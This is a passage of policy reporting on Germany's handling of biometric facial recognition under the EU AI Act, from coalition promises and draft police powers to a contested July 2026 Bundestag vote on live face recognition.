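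In November 2022, shortly before the Council adopted its position, 24 organisations used AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (2022) to remind the German government of its coalition agreement's promise on biometric identification. Germany argued for a ban on live identification, but most other governments opposed it. It had already backed down on identification from recordings. Basic Thinking called this retreat a breach of the coalition agreement, which seems fair because the promise did not distinguish between live images and recordings.

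Germany could still have kept the promise through national law. In May 2024 the European Commission told the Bundestag that the Act sets minimum standards for both kinds of identification, which member states may tighten. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide by the digital-rights network EDRi, points out that they can do so at any time.

In August 2024 the German interior ministry published a draft law to let police compare faces from footage of violent crimes with photographs on social media. Biometric Update reported that the next coalition, of CDU/CSU and SPD, included retrospective biometric identification in its 2025 coalition agreement. In *Commentary on the coalition agreement*, written for heise online, Steiner found "a frightening picture of the digital world" in that document. He objected that it treats digital technology as a tool for security and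 the economy, and data protection as a nuisance.

AlgorithmWatch (2026) lists the powers the government was planning by April 2026. Federal police forces would be able to compare faces with public images from the internet to prevent threats, and investigators could do so to find suspects and even witnesses. The migration office could check asylum seekers without a valid passport.

These plans may conflict with another prohibition in Article 5, which bans AI systems that build face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or from surveillance cameras. A search across the whole internet would be very slow unless someone had already collected and indexed the faces. The Bundestag's research service examined the plans and called such matching technically and legally contested. In Digitale Gesellschaft's *Es werden alle überwacht* (2025), rights groups recalled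 that experts had already doubted whether the previous coalition's similar plans were compatible with the constitution and EU law.

The Left Party proposed the opposite in a Bundestag motion, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, which criticised the Act for lacking a clear ban on remote identification in public.

In July 2026 the Bundestag voted to let the Federal Police use live face recognition when there is an urgent danger to the state or a person. According to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*, a video appeared to show that fewer than the necessary 316 members were in the chamber. The result needed confirmation, which could come after the summer recess at the earliest, and the law then needed approval from the Bundesrat, which represents the German states. A repeat vote would probably pass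 too, since the two governing parties have enough seats.
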